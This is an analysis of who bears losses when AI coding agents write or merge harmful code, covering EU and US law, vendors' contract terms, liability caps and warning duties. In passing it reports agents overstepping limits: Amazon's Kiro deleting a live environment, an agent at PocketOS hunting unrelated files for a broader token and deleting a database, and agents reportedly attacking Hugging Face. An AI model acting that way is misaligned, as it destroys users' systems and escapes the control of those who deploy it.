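The vendor probably has no duty under the Cyber Resilience Act to report a flaw its agent introduced by mistake or to warn users about it, because the flaw is in the users' products rather than in the agent. Manufacturers have to tell the maintainer of a component about a flaw in it, but a vendor does not normally maintain the code its agent writes for others. This could change if an attacker had tampered with the agent so that it inserted malicious code. That would be a severe incident affecting the vendor's own product, and the vendor would have to report it and inform the affected users.

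If the flaw led to large leaks across many of the projects, the model's developer might have to report a serious incident under Article 55 of the AI Act. The report would go to the AI Office, not to the other users.

The state laws would almost certainly not apply. Losses averaging just over $2 million per project would total more than $1 billion, but they might not count as a single incident, and an ordinary coding error is not a kind of catastrophe that SB 53 covers.

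| Legal duty | Checkout fails for six hours | Customer records leak | Same flaw in 500 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably none | The shop, if an attacker used the hole in its app | Each maker of installed software whose product an attacker exploited; the vendor if someone tampered with its agent |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | None | None | None, unless a user's own product is high-risk and causes a serious incident |
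| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | None | Probably none | The model's developer, if serious harm follows on a large scale |
| GDPR | Probably none | The shop | Each user responsible for leaked personal data |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | None for an ordinary coding error |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | None | Probably none for an ordinary coding error |

### Should vendors have to warn other users?

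None of these laws clearly requires a vendor to warn 500 users about an ordinary flaw, even if several of those users have already reported it. The main reason to create such a duty is that often only the vendor can identify the people at risk. A manufacturer already has to inform users when attackers exploit a flaw in its product. Someone whose agent wrote a vulnerability into their code needs a warning as much as someone who installed a vulnerable package. It would also take much less work for the vendor to investigate once than for 500 teams to find the same flaw separately.

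A vendor can warn customers about a flaw without access to their code. This matters because vendors may not keep or read that code. Some businesses choose a service because it deletes their sessions quickly, and they would not want the vendor searching private projects for mistakes. The vendor can instead use account records to find out who used the model version, and send those users a scanner rule to run on their own machines. It can estimate how often the flaw occurs by giving the model a few hundred test tasks.

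Relying on the vendor to warn users works less well when the vendor doesn't know who they are, as with a model that anyone can download. If another company's coding agent uses the model, the model's developer would have to warn that company, which would then warn its users.

Early warnings could also help attackers. A message to thousands of accounts is unlikely to stay secret, and anyone who learns the pattern can search public code for it or test live websites. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with a similar risk by letting national teams delay sharing some reports and by restricting information about unfixed flaws to those who need it. A vendor could likewise warn users privately before publishing, but it would still have no obvious publication date, because 500 teams would repair their code at different times.

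Secrecy may not protect users for long. An attacker can ask the same model to write a hundred invoice pages and look for repeated mistakes. Wiz's AI system also found the Snowflake flaw only five days after the merge, with no warning to guide it. A private warning with a ready-made check seems safer than silence when a flaw is serious and easy to find, but a short delay makes more sense when it is hard to find and has no known repair.

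People ignore warnings when they get too many. Suppose 100,000 accounts used the faulty model version and 500 have the flaw. If the vendor emails everyone, only one recipient in 200 has anything to fix. After a few such emails, many users would stop reading them. The Commission's draft guidance similarly argues that limiting reports to serious incidents keeps authorities from receiving a stream of information that requires no action.

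A scanner rule would help here too. Suppose it runs automatically in each project, finds 95% of the flaws and wrongly flags 0.1% of unaffected projects. It would alert 475 teams with the flaw and about 100 without it, so more than four-fifths of the alerts would be correct. The Cyber Resilience Act already encourages manufacturers to send user notices in a machine-readable format. But these error rates are illustrative, and a missing permission check may be much harder to detect reliably than a known unsafe command.

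A reasonable duty would therefore be narrow. A vendor with good evidence that a model version repeatedly wrote the same serious flaw would have to warn the accounts that used it and, where possible, give them a way to check for the flaw. The vendor would not have to search customers' code or send a notice about every bug.

Even this narrow duty would give vendors a reason to avoid looking for evidence, since a vendor that never learned of a flaw would not have to warn anyone. To prevent this, the law could also require vendors to accept reports from users, compare them, and test their models for repeated flaws. Users would also need a reason to report. The Cyber Resilience Act offers a possible model, because voluntarily reporting a flaw places no additional obligations on the person who reports it.

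## What vendors' terms promise users

No law clearly requires a vendor to warn users about an ordinary flaw its agent wrote. A vendor could promise a warning, help or money in its contract, but the standard contracts offer very little of this. Under them, users get the code and bear nearly all the losses it causes.

### Who owns the code and who answers for it

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) covers 14 contract documents for nine AI coding tools, from vendors including OpenAI, GitHub, Anthropic, Cursor and Replit. Two researchers independently read the versions that were online on February 12, 2026, and compared their clauses on ownership, responsibility, data and delegated work.

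All nine vendors offered similar terms, which give the user rights in the output and responsibility for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI, for example, assigns its rights to the user, who must evaluate the output, with human review where appropriate. Treude thinks this arrangement makes sense for a tool that assists a programmer who is watching closely. It is less suitable when an agent plans and carries out a large change alone, because the contracts treat everything the agent does as the user's own use of the product.

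Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since October 8, 2025, now define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software. Under these terms, the user is still responsible for all Actions and should not rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy.

Farrag and Saber asked whether such contracts match how the products work. For the September 2026 version of their study, they archived 121 web documents, including the agents' documentation, GitHub's rules for controlling changes, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. For each of their nine steps from task to release, they recorded who may act, who did act, who must check the work, who bears the consequences, and what record remains.

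The study found that no contract assigns responsibility at any particular step. A search of the 18 policy documents for words naming the nine steps found none used in that sense. "Assignment" meant transferring the contract or licence, and "approval" meant things like agreeing to a legal settlement. The contracts never mention merging. One author did most of the coding of the documents, but anyone can repeat the word search.

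Under the vendor's terms, the person who set the task, the reviewer who approved the change and the colleague who merged it are all "the user", so a company can't use the contract to decide which of them should have caught the fault. The contract may not cover the people who merged the change at all. If a stranger's agent sends a pull request to an open-source project, the stranger has agreed to the vendor's terms, but the project's maintainers may have no contract with that vendor.

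### Cursor's approval product and its terms

Anysphere, which makes Cursor, has separate contracts for individuals and businesses. Its *Terms of Service*, which Farrag and Saber date to August 13, 2026, apply to individuals. Clause 1.4 makes the user responsible for "evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". Suggestions include code and any other output. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, reports that Anysphere added this acceptance of risk on June 19, 2025.

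Clause 1.7 covers features that run code without manual review. A user who turns one on assumes all the risks, including outages, defects and lost data, and must provide suitable safeguards, testing and monitoring.

Neither clause mentions an agent that approves pull requests, although Cursor sells one. Farrag and Saber point out that this product, *PR Routing & Approval*, does the evaluation that clause 1.4 leaves to the user. Clause 1.7 probably doesn't apply, because approving code is different from running it.

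If the product rates the agent's faulty invoice page as low risk and approves it, the user is still responsible under clause 1.4. People who delegate an evaluation normally remain responsible for it, even if they delegate it to the vendor's own software. Anysphere sells a judgement that the change was safe enough to merge, but the user bears the loss if that judgement is wrong.

### No promise that the code works

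A warranty is a promise about the quality of a product. In a warranty disclaimer, the vendor declines to make such promises and, as far as the law allows, excludes any that the law would otherwise add to the sale. Vendors usually write that they provide the service "as is".

In its August 2025 terms, quoted by Treude, Replit warns that AI-generated code may be wrong or incomplete and accepts "no responsibility or liability for the accuracy of content on the Service". GitHub's *Terms of Service* also offer the service as is. Anysphere's terms add that the company does not promise to correct errors and has no obligation to provide support. If a subscriber reports that a model keeps leaving out the same permission check, those terms do not oblige Anysphere to fix the model.

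These disclaimers are standard for consumer AI services. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as of November 6, 2025. All six disclaimed warranties, and none gave any assurance of accuracy, performance or stability, even for paid services.

### GitHub's different duties for individuals and businesses

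GitHub requires individual users to review, test and validate AI output before they use it. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to contracts, dates the current terms for individuals to April 27, 2026. But Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the three documents GitHub publishes for customers with volume licences. They searched for 21 words or phrases that could express a duty to check output. Nine appeared in the terms for individuals. Of the three volume-licence documents, the generative AI terms contained none and the other two contained one each, but neither use created a duty.

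Perhaps GitHub assumes that businesses need no reminder to test code. Omitting the reminder doesn't seem to be general industry practice, since Anthropic tells businesses as well as other users to check output. Sourcegraph, which also sells a coding assistant, has even shorter AI terms than GitHub, but they make business customers solely responsible for reviewing and validating output.

GitHub's silence on whether customers must check the code gives a business little protection after a harmful merge. It doesn't make GitHub responsible for the code, and customers may still have a duty to check it under general law or other documents that GitHub's agreement refers to. Farrag and Saber did not retrieve those documents. Customers may also struggle to work out which terms apply. One GitHub document from April 2026 sent Copilot's business customers to product terms that GitHub had marked as out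 of date since March 5.

### Who pays if an outsider sues

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal costs, usually after a third party makes a claim. Vendors give business customers some indemnities, mainly for intellectual property claims. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, the vendor will defend a customer if, for example, a rival claims that the agent's output copied the rival's code. Neither indemnity covers a shop whose customers sue because their invoices leaked.

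Even the intellectual-property promise has conditions. Anysphere's does not cover output if the customer has disabled a safety system or should have known that the output probably infringed someone's rights. Treude reports that OpenAI's enterprise terms similarly exclude customers who disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

Users also indemnify vendors, and some of these indemnities are much broader. Replit's users must cover any loss Replit suffers from their use of the platform. Anthropic requires individual subscribers to cover claims connected with products they develop using its services. If the customers whose invoices leaked sued Anthropic as well as the shop, an owner on an individual plan might have to pay Anthropic's legal fees and any damages. The consumer terms limit what Anthropic owes the subscriber but set no limit on this payment.

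Cursor's maker, Anysphere, asks individual users for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims arising from misuse of the service, breaches of its terms or the law, and inputs that violate someone's rights. It doesn't cover an ordinary bug, but it could cover a leak that broke data-protection law. Business customers face less risk. Anthropic asks them to cover claims about the data they supplied or about prohibited uses, so a business that followed the rules would not normally owe anything for a bug.

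### A $50,000 loss on a $20 subscription

Suppose the shop's owner has paid for an agent's $20-a-month individual plan for a year. The agent writes a checkout change, the owner merges it, and orders fail for a weekend. The shop loses $30,000 in profit, spends $12,000 compensating customers and pays $8,000 for repairs, a total of $50,000.

The owner first needs a legal basis for a claim. The vendor has promised nothing about the quality of the code, so the owner might have to argue that the vendor was negligent. Under clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms, the owner has also accepted the risks of using the code.

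The terms also limit the kinds of loss a user can claim. Anysphere excludes indirect losses, including lost profits, which rules out at least the $30,000. Anthropic excludes both indirect and direct losses, which, taken literally, would leave nothing to claim.

If part of the claim survives, a liability cap sets the most the vendor will pay. Both companies' individual terms use the same formula:

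cap = the greater of $100 and the fees paid in the previous six months

The owner has paid 6 × $20 = $120 in that period, so the cap is $120. Even if the owner won every other argument, they would still bear $49,880, or 99.76% of the loss. A subscriber who joined two months ago would have paid only $40, so the $100 minimum would apply. Someone paying $200 a month would have a cap of $1,200. For the cap to reach $50,000, the owner would have to pay more than $8,300 a month.

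Anysphere counts the six months back from the event that gave rise to the claim, while Anthropic counts them back from the date the loss first arose. The difference matters when a fault stays hidden. If the owner cancelled the subscription in January and the faulty code first caused a loss in December, the owner would have paid nothing in the six months before the loss, and Anthropic's cap would fall to $100. Under Anysphere's wording, the owner could argue that the event was the agent's original mistake, which would make the cap $120.

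Users may also discover a hidden fault too late to bring a claim. Anysphere requires users to bring claims under US federal law within one year of the event, and claims under state law within two. The flaw in the shop's invoice page went unnoticed for fourteen months. If the event was the merge of that page, the shop would be too late to bring a federal claim and would have ten months left to bring a state one.

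Even a strong claim would rarely be worth bringing for $120. Anysphere requires users to try to settle informally before suing in one of two Texas counties, and it bars class actions. If the same flaw cost 500 subscribers $50,000 each, each would have to sue separately, and together they could recover at most $60,000 of their $25 million in losses.

### What a business agreement adds

An agent's terms can depend on the user's plan. According to Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*, the consumer terms cover Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, while the commercial terms cover it on the Team and Enterprise plans and through the API, Anthropic's service for connecting other software to its models. A company whose programmers use their own Pro subscriptions may be relying on consumer terms without knowing it.

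Both companies' business agreements base the cap on twelve months of fees. If the shop had ten business accounts at an assumed $40 a month each, it would have paid $4,800 in a year. Both agreements exclude lost profits, so the shop again could not recover the $30,000. It could recover at most $4,800 of the remaining $20,000, and only if the vendor was legally at fault. It would still bear at least $45,200 of the loss.

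Anysphere warrants to business customers, but not to individuals, that its service will work substantially as its documentation describes. If a software fault made *PR Routing & Approval* accept a pull request above the team's risk ceiling, the business could argue that Anysphere had breached this warranty. That argument would be much harder to make if the product wrongly scored a change as low risk, because the documentation does not promise that every score is correct.

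Anysphere's business cap also doesn't apply to gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. But the separate exclusion of lost data, revenue and profits has no such exception, so under the contract's wording Anysphere would not owe the shop its $30,000 in lost profit even if it had been grossly negligent. Anthropic lifts its limits only for indemnities, not for gross negligence.

A team that lets a beta agent merge changes takes on extra financial risk as well as technical risk, because vendors accept less liability for beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for a beta service at the lesser of $1,000 and twelve months' fees, which would reduce the shop's maximum from $4,800 to $1,000. Anysphere accepts no liability for beta services.

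Some business customers also get a service-level agreement, which typically promises that a service will be available for a certain share of each month and credits future bills if it isn't. Treude's comparison included a 2023 agreement for Amazon's coding assistant CodeWhisperer. Such credits would rarely help after a harmful merge, because the agent was available when it wrote the faulty code. Anthropic and Anysphere do not promise uninterrupted service in their standard business terms, so a customer who wants credits for outages would need a separate commitment.

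### Which remedies a user can count on

A team that has merged a harmful change may want the vendor to provide help undoing it, notification if the agent made the same mistake elsewhere, a refund of its fees, and compensation. The table shows whether vendors promise each of these in the contracts above, offer it as a product feature, or might provide it voluntarily.

| Remedy | Promised by contract | Offered as a product feature | At the vendor's discretion |
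|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | No | Yes, such as GitHub's Revert button and Replit's rollback | Help with a difficult recovery |
| Notice of a flaw the agent wrote | No | Only in part, since scanners can flag known patterns | A warning to other users |
| Refund of fees | Only in narrow cases unrelated to ordinary bugs | No | Yes, as Replit's chief executive promised after the July 2025 deletion |
| Damages for harmful code | No, and the cap limits any claim the user can establish | No | A voluntary payment |

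Anysphere makes business customers responsible for their own backups and accepts no obligation to recover data they have submitted to the service. An undo feature therefore comes with no promise of recovery, and customers need another copy in case a rollback fails.

Anthropic promises individual subscribers 30 days' notice before raising subscription fees, and Anysphere generally promises businesses at least 30 days' notice of contract changes that materially affect their rights. Both companies therefore have a way to contact their customers, but their terms contain no similar promise to tell customers that a model version has been writing insecure code.

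Refunds mostly depend on how the subscription ends. Anysphere will refund the unused part of an individual's subscription if it cancels for a reason other than the user's breach. Business customers can recover unused prepaid fees if they end the agreement because Anysphere seriously breached it and did not fix the breach within 30 days. Otherwise, fees are generally non-refundable unless the law requires a refund. A full month's refund would cover 0.04% of the $20 subscriber's $50,000 loss.

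### The vendors' case for these terms

A vendor charging everyone $20 a month can't easily tell how much each subscriber stands to lose. One may be building a hobby website while another uses the same plan for a system that handles millions of dollars a day. Anthropic and Anysphere both state in their consumer terms that they would not offer the service without the limits on their liability.

Suppose a vendor has a million subscribers, and each year one in a thousand loses $50,000. Paying those losses in full would cost $50 million a year, or about $4.17 per subscriber per month. Ten more losses of $5 million each would double that cost. If the vendor raised everyone's price to cover them, hobbyists would be paying for risks they did not create, and some would leave. People with valuable systems would have more reason to join, which would raise the cost further. The vendor could ask about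 each customer's business and charge accordingly, as an insurer does, but that would be expensive for a $20 product.

Users also control much of the risk. They decide whether an agent can push to the main branch, how thoroughly to test its work, and whether to keep backups on a separate system. They can limit the damage by releasing changes in stages, which the vendor usually can't do for them. If the vendor paid for every loss, some users would take less care.

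This argument is weaker when the vendor chooses the settings. Farrag and Saber report that on Pro, Max and Team plans, Claude Code normally starts in auto mode, in which a model acts as the reviewer. Auto mode is off by default on Enterprise plans, where customers are more likely to have staff who manage such risks. Many individual subscribers will never have decided whether to use auto mode.

Vendors have good reason to cap compensation for large business losses, because each user's exposure is hard to price. That difficulty doesn't prevent them from promising to refund a month's fee after a serious fault, or to warn users when they confirm that a model version keeps making the same dangerous mistake. The refund would cost the vendor $20 whether the subscriber runs a hobby site or a bank, and the warning would cost about the same to send to either.

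## Whether vendors should compensate users

Standard contracts leave users with nearly all the losses their agents cause. Whether that is fair depends partly on who caused the loss, which can be hard to determine even within a single company.

### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud customers in one of its two mainland China regions lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) dates the outage to the middle of the month and gives its length as about 13 hours. The following February, the Financial Times reported that, according to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which summarises the report, says Kiro determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the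 environment".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual command could have caused the same outage. Amazon told CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*) that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless a user configures it otherwise. It also stressed that the outage affected one minor service and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

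These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon disputed the cause of the outage but did not deny in its statements that Kiro deleted the environment. If Kiro did delete it, either narrower permissions or a different choice by Kiro would have prevented the outage. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to do so, and nobody has published an estimate of either likelihood.

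Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The rule restricts what users can do, which fits Amazon's explanation, but a company worried about its agent's judgement might have added the same rule.

Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, reportedly acted directly on a running system, so the outage did not involve a harmful merged change or an approved pull request. Because Amazon was both the vendor and the user, calling the outage "user error" did not change who paid. If an outside company had been running Kiro, that label would have determined whether the company or Amazon paid.

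### The argument for vendor liability

The case for making vendors pay has four premises:

1. The vendor shapes how the agent behaves.
2. The vendor can see failures across many users.
3. The vendor can therefore prevent losses more cheaply than users can.
4. Whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear its cost.

The last premise comes from the economic analysis of law, where the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". A vendor that has to pay $50,000 for a loss it could prevent for $10,000 will prevent the loss without a regulator telling it how. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model state law on similar reasoning. The law would treat the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, so that liability falls on those who can test the models and make them safe.

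#### Behaviour and permissions

A vendor chooses or trains the model, writes the agent's standing instructions and decides which actions need approval by default. Users can change the settings, but they can't do much about a model's tendency to guess.

The natural objection to this premise is that the user set the permissions, which is also Amazon's defence. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) similarly points out that organisations decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to give it and which risks to accept.

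The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 shows a limit of this objection. Raj reports in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds* that the company's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task, looked for an access token, and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete a storage volume. PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it, but it had not decided to let the agent delete databases.

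Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that Crane emphasised the surrounding systems more than the agent's behaviour, including the hosting company Railway, whose interface did not ask for confirmation before the deletion. The loss therefore involved PocketOS, Railway, Cursor's maker and Anthropic, which made the model.

An agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do, but the likelihood of that damage also depends on how the agent behaves. A user who switches off an approval step has accepted some of the risk, but it's much harder to argue that they accepted the risk of the agent searching unrelated files for a key with broader permissions.

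#### The reviewer's approval

If a model omits the same permission check in 500 projects, the vendor can learn about the pattern from a handful of reports, while each user sees only one faulty page. A vendor asked for compensation can reply that someone on the user's team reviewed that page and approved the merge. This is often true, since by early 2026 people were reviewing most merged agent pull requests. A reviewer may also know things the vendor can't, such as a plan to open a private folder to the public.

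A reviewer's approval of a faulty change shows only that the reviewer had a chance to catch the fault, and some faults are much easier to catch than others. Suppose the vendor's tests show that the model omits a permission check in 3% of the invoice pages it writes. A reviewer who knew this would look for the check first. If the vendor kept the finding to itself, it has a weak case that the reviewer should have caught the flaw. It has a good case if the mistake was obvious and had never happened before.

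The objection is even weaker if the vendor's own product approved the change, as Cursor can, because no one on the user's team judged it.

#### The cost of prevention

Suppose 100,000 accounts use the model that omits the permission check. The vendor might spend $300,000 to find the pattern and correct the model. If each account instead spent $50 of staff time looking for the flaw, the total would be $5 million, about 17 times as much. The vendor can clearly prevent the loss from this flaw more cheaply than its users can.

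For perhaps $600 a year, a shop could limit the loss from a weekend checkout failure by releasing changes to a few customers first and setting an alarm for a sudden drop in orders. These precautions might end the failure within an hour. The vendor can't set them up for the shop, so to prevent the loss by itself, it would have to build an agent that almost never made a mistake in anyone's checkout.

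Losses depend heavily on users' own safeguards. With a separate daily backup, PocketOS would have lost about a day of records instead of having to rebuild three months' worth.

The usual reply is that a court can divide the loss. If the shop was 40% responsible because it released the change to everyone at once, the vendor would pay $30,000 of a $50,000 loss, and both would have a reason to be more careful. But someone has to decide the percentages, and software can't pay any share assigned to it.

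*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) used mock jurors to study who bears the share of fault assigned to an AI system. In its reference case, that share is 15%, or $7,500 of a $50,000 loss. If the company deploying the system absorbed all of it, the company would bear 55% of the fault, the user 35% and the victim 10%. If jurors instead move some of the 15% to the user or the victim, the user pays more or the victim receives less.

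#### Prices and carelessness

Harmful changes cause losses whether or not the vendor pays for them. A few unlucky users now bear those losses in full, while vendor liability would spread them across all subscribers through slightly higher prices. Vendors' worries about higher prices and careless users are still reasonable.

In a 1944 case about a waitress injured by an exploding soda bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made the classic argument for spreading losses. He wrote that the risk "can be insured by the manufacturer and distributed among the public". *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* argues that this reasoning extends to most companies that train and deploy AI.

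The product liability argument for compensation applies better to some victims than to others. The waitress in Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co. had no contract with the bottler and no practical way to protect herself from a defective bottle. A shop that uses a coding agent can compare suppliers, keep backups and buy insurance. The shop's customers are in nearly the same position as the waitress, since they probably don't know that an agent wrote the checkout software.

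Vendors can be careless too. A vendor whose contract caps compensation at $120 has almost no direct financial reason to prevent a $50,000 loss. It still has a reputation to protect, and Replit began separating development databases from live ones after a single well-publicised deletion. But this incentive is strongest when a failure is dramatic and public, and a missing permission check in a private project may never reach the news.

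The premises support making vendors pay for losses from repeated flaws that they knew about or could have found cheaply, but not for every financial loss an agent's code causes.

### What EU law gives

The EU has partly adopted vendor liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they took all reasonable care. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. The main exception is free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

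The directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. The original text applied only after December 9, so products launched on the 9th fell under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap.

Agents already on sale stay under the previous directive, from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. An update can bring an older agent under the new rules if it counts as a "substantial modification". Broadly, the update must change what the product does in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and must create or increase a danger. Vendors regularly put new models into existing agents, so courts will probably have to decide whether a new model counts as a substantial modification.

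#### Who can claim, and for what

Only a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company, can suffer damage that the directive compensates. The damage must be one of the following:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data, unless someone uses the data for professional purposes

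Suppose a woman in Lyon uses an agent to maintain a small program that organises her family photographs, and the agent merges a clean-up script that deletes 20 years of them. If she can restore them from a free backup, the directive does not treat the deletion as a financial loss. If she has to pay a specialist €900 to recover them, she can claim that cost if she proves that the agent was defective and caused the deletion.

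If she occasionally sells prints from the same collection, the photographs are partly professional data, and the directive excludes them. If the script had destroyed her laptop, she could still claim for it, because the directive excludes property only if it is used exclusively for work. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

The Tom's Hardware headline *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a similar loss, which included a year of lecture notes. The professor is a natural person, but lecture notes are professional data, so the directive would not cover this kind of loss either.

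Most claims for business losses fail under the directive for more than one reason. Our shop cannot claim because it is a company. Even if its owner traded as an individual, the order database would be excluded as professional data, and lost sales are pure economic loss, which does not give rise to a claim by itself. The directive therefore does not cover any of the $50,000 checkout loss. It does not cover leaks of personal data either, although the GDPR gives people a separate right to compensation for those.

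#### Defects, proof and contract terms

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. An agent that writes slow or clumsy code is not defective in this sense, because the test is safety rather than usefulness. A general warning that AI makes mistakes can't make an unsafe product safe. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm it causes.

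The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the person need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The vendor can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for certain products.

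A court can reduce the award if the injured person was careless, for example by ignoring a security update, but not because an attacker also contributed to the harm.

Contract terms cannot limit any of this. If the woman in Lyon has a valid claim for €900, a clause capping the vendor's liability at $100 has no effect on it.

#### When the shop's customers are the victims

The directive could leave a business that uses an agent worse off. Suppose the shop's phone app prints customers' photographs on mugs, and a merged change deletes some of the original photographs from their phones. The customers can claim against the shop because it is the app's manufacturer, even though an agent wrote the code.

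The shop would want the vendor to share the cost. The directive leaves claims between liable companies to national law, but the vendor may not be liable. The recitals exclude "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product, so the vendor could argue that it supplied only text. The shop might answer that the agent itself was defective, or that the code became a defective component once it was part of the app. No court has yet had the chance to rule on this.

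The ban on limiting liability also protects only the injured person. A cap in the vendor's terms could still bind the shop, which might then pay its customers in full and recover almost nothing from the vendor.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over harm from AI. But the Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). European users therefore depend on their contracts and national law to recover business losses.

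### What US law gives

An American shop that can't rely on its contract would probably sue for negligence, claiming that the vendor failed to take reasonable care. Its main obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which courts generally do not allow negligence claims for financial losses that don't result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, the California Supreme Court considered a leak that had driven thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses lost customers and income, but the court refused to let them recover these losses in negligence, because the leak had not damaged their property.

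A claim for the shop's lost profit would normally fail for the same reason. If the agent's code had instead switched off a freezer and spoiled $5,000 of stock, the shop would have a stronger claim, because stock is property. American courts have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as property.

One reason for the rule is that financial losses can spread without obvious limit. An outage at one shop can cost its suppliers, their employees and the café next door. Another is that businesses can divide financial risks between themselves by contract. This second reason applies to a vendor and its user, although a subscriber paying $20 a month can't really negotiate. The shop's customers have no contract with the vendor, so it doesn't apply to them. States recognise various exceptions, some of which depend on a special relationship between the parties, so the outcome is not always certain.

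Strict product liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but the economic loss rule usually applies there too. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that American courts often refuse to treat software as a product, reasoning that it supplies only information and recommendations. Claimants must then rely on negligence, and those claims can fail because it is harder to show that anyone could have foreseen the harm when an agent acts independently.

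That reasoning seems weak for coding agents. An agent that edits files and merges them does much more than recommend something.

#### Proposals in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. It would also impose civil penalties, according to a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, but these normally go to the government rather than to the people harmed.

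The clause probably wouldn't help users much. The shop is the vendor's customer, so it does not look like a third party. The shop's own customers do, but it isn't obvious that a bug in an invoice page is an action "against" them. The clause fits an agent that breaks into another company's systems much better.

Other bills also focus on outsiders. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability if the agents hack something (Dickinson Wright, 2026, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*). Dickinson Wright contrasts this with the updated terms of one large AI provider, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.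 A business could then be liable to outsiders under the act and have no claim against the provider under its contract.

The AI LEAD Act would help users more directly. The text published by the U.S. Congress has a section on developers' liability for harm to a "business or consumer". The Senate Judiciary Committee says the bill applies product liability law to AI systems, which would let people sue over defective design or a failure to warn. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would become unenforceable. A user who lost $50,000 could challenge a $120 liability cap on those grounds.

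Congress has not passed any of these proposals. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Claims so far

There seems to be no public court judgment or paid claim over a harmful change that a coding agent merged. In the nearest examples, agents acted directly on live systems. Replit's chief executive promised Jason Lemkin a refund after the July 2025 deletion, but a voluntary refund is not a legal claim. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes Crane as writing that PocketOS had "contacted legal counsel", but doesn't say whom the company might sue.

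Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public-interest law non-profit has sued OpenAI in California over a July 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The non-profit argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to stop them. The case could help establish what AI companies owe outsiders, but Hugging Face was not the user of those agents, and the case does not concern merged code.

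The lack of public claims is weak evidence about how many users have lost money, because companies often settle privately and liability caps discourage lawsuits.

### Four ways to handle one loss

Suppose a future law removed the contract cap and the economic loss rule. The shop's owner has lost $50,000 to the checkout failure, and a court would hold the shop 40% responsible for releasing the change to everyone at once. The vendor again has a million subscribers, 1,000 of whom suffer a similar loss each year. The probabilities and costs below are also invented, but they show how the choice of system affects the result.

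#### Fault liability

Under fault liability, the owner has to show that the vendor was careless. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the losses it would probably have prevented. The 1,000 losses total $50 million a year, so a precaution that prevented a tenth of them would save $5 million. If it cost only $2 million, the vendor was careless to skip it.

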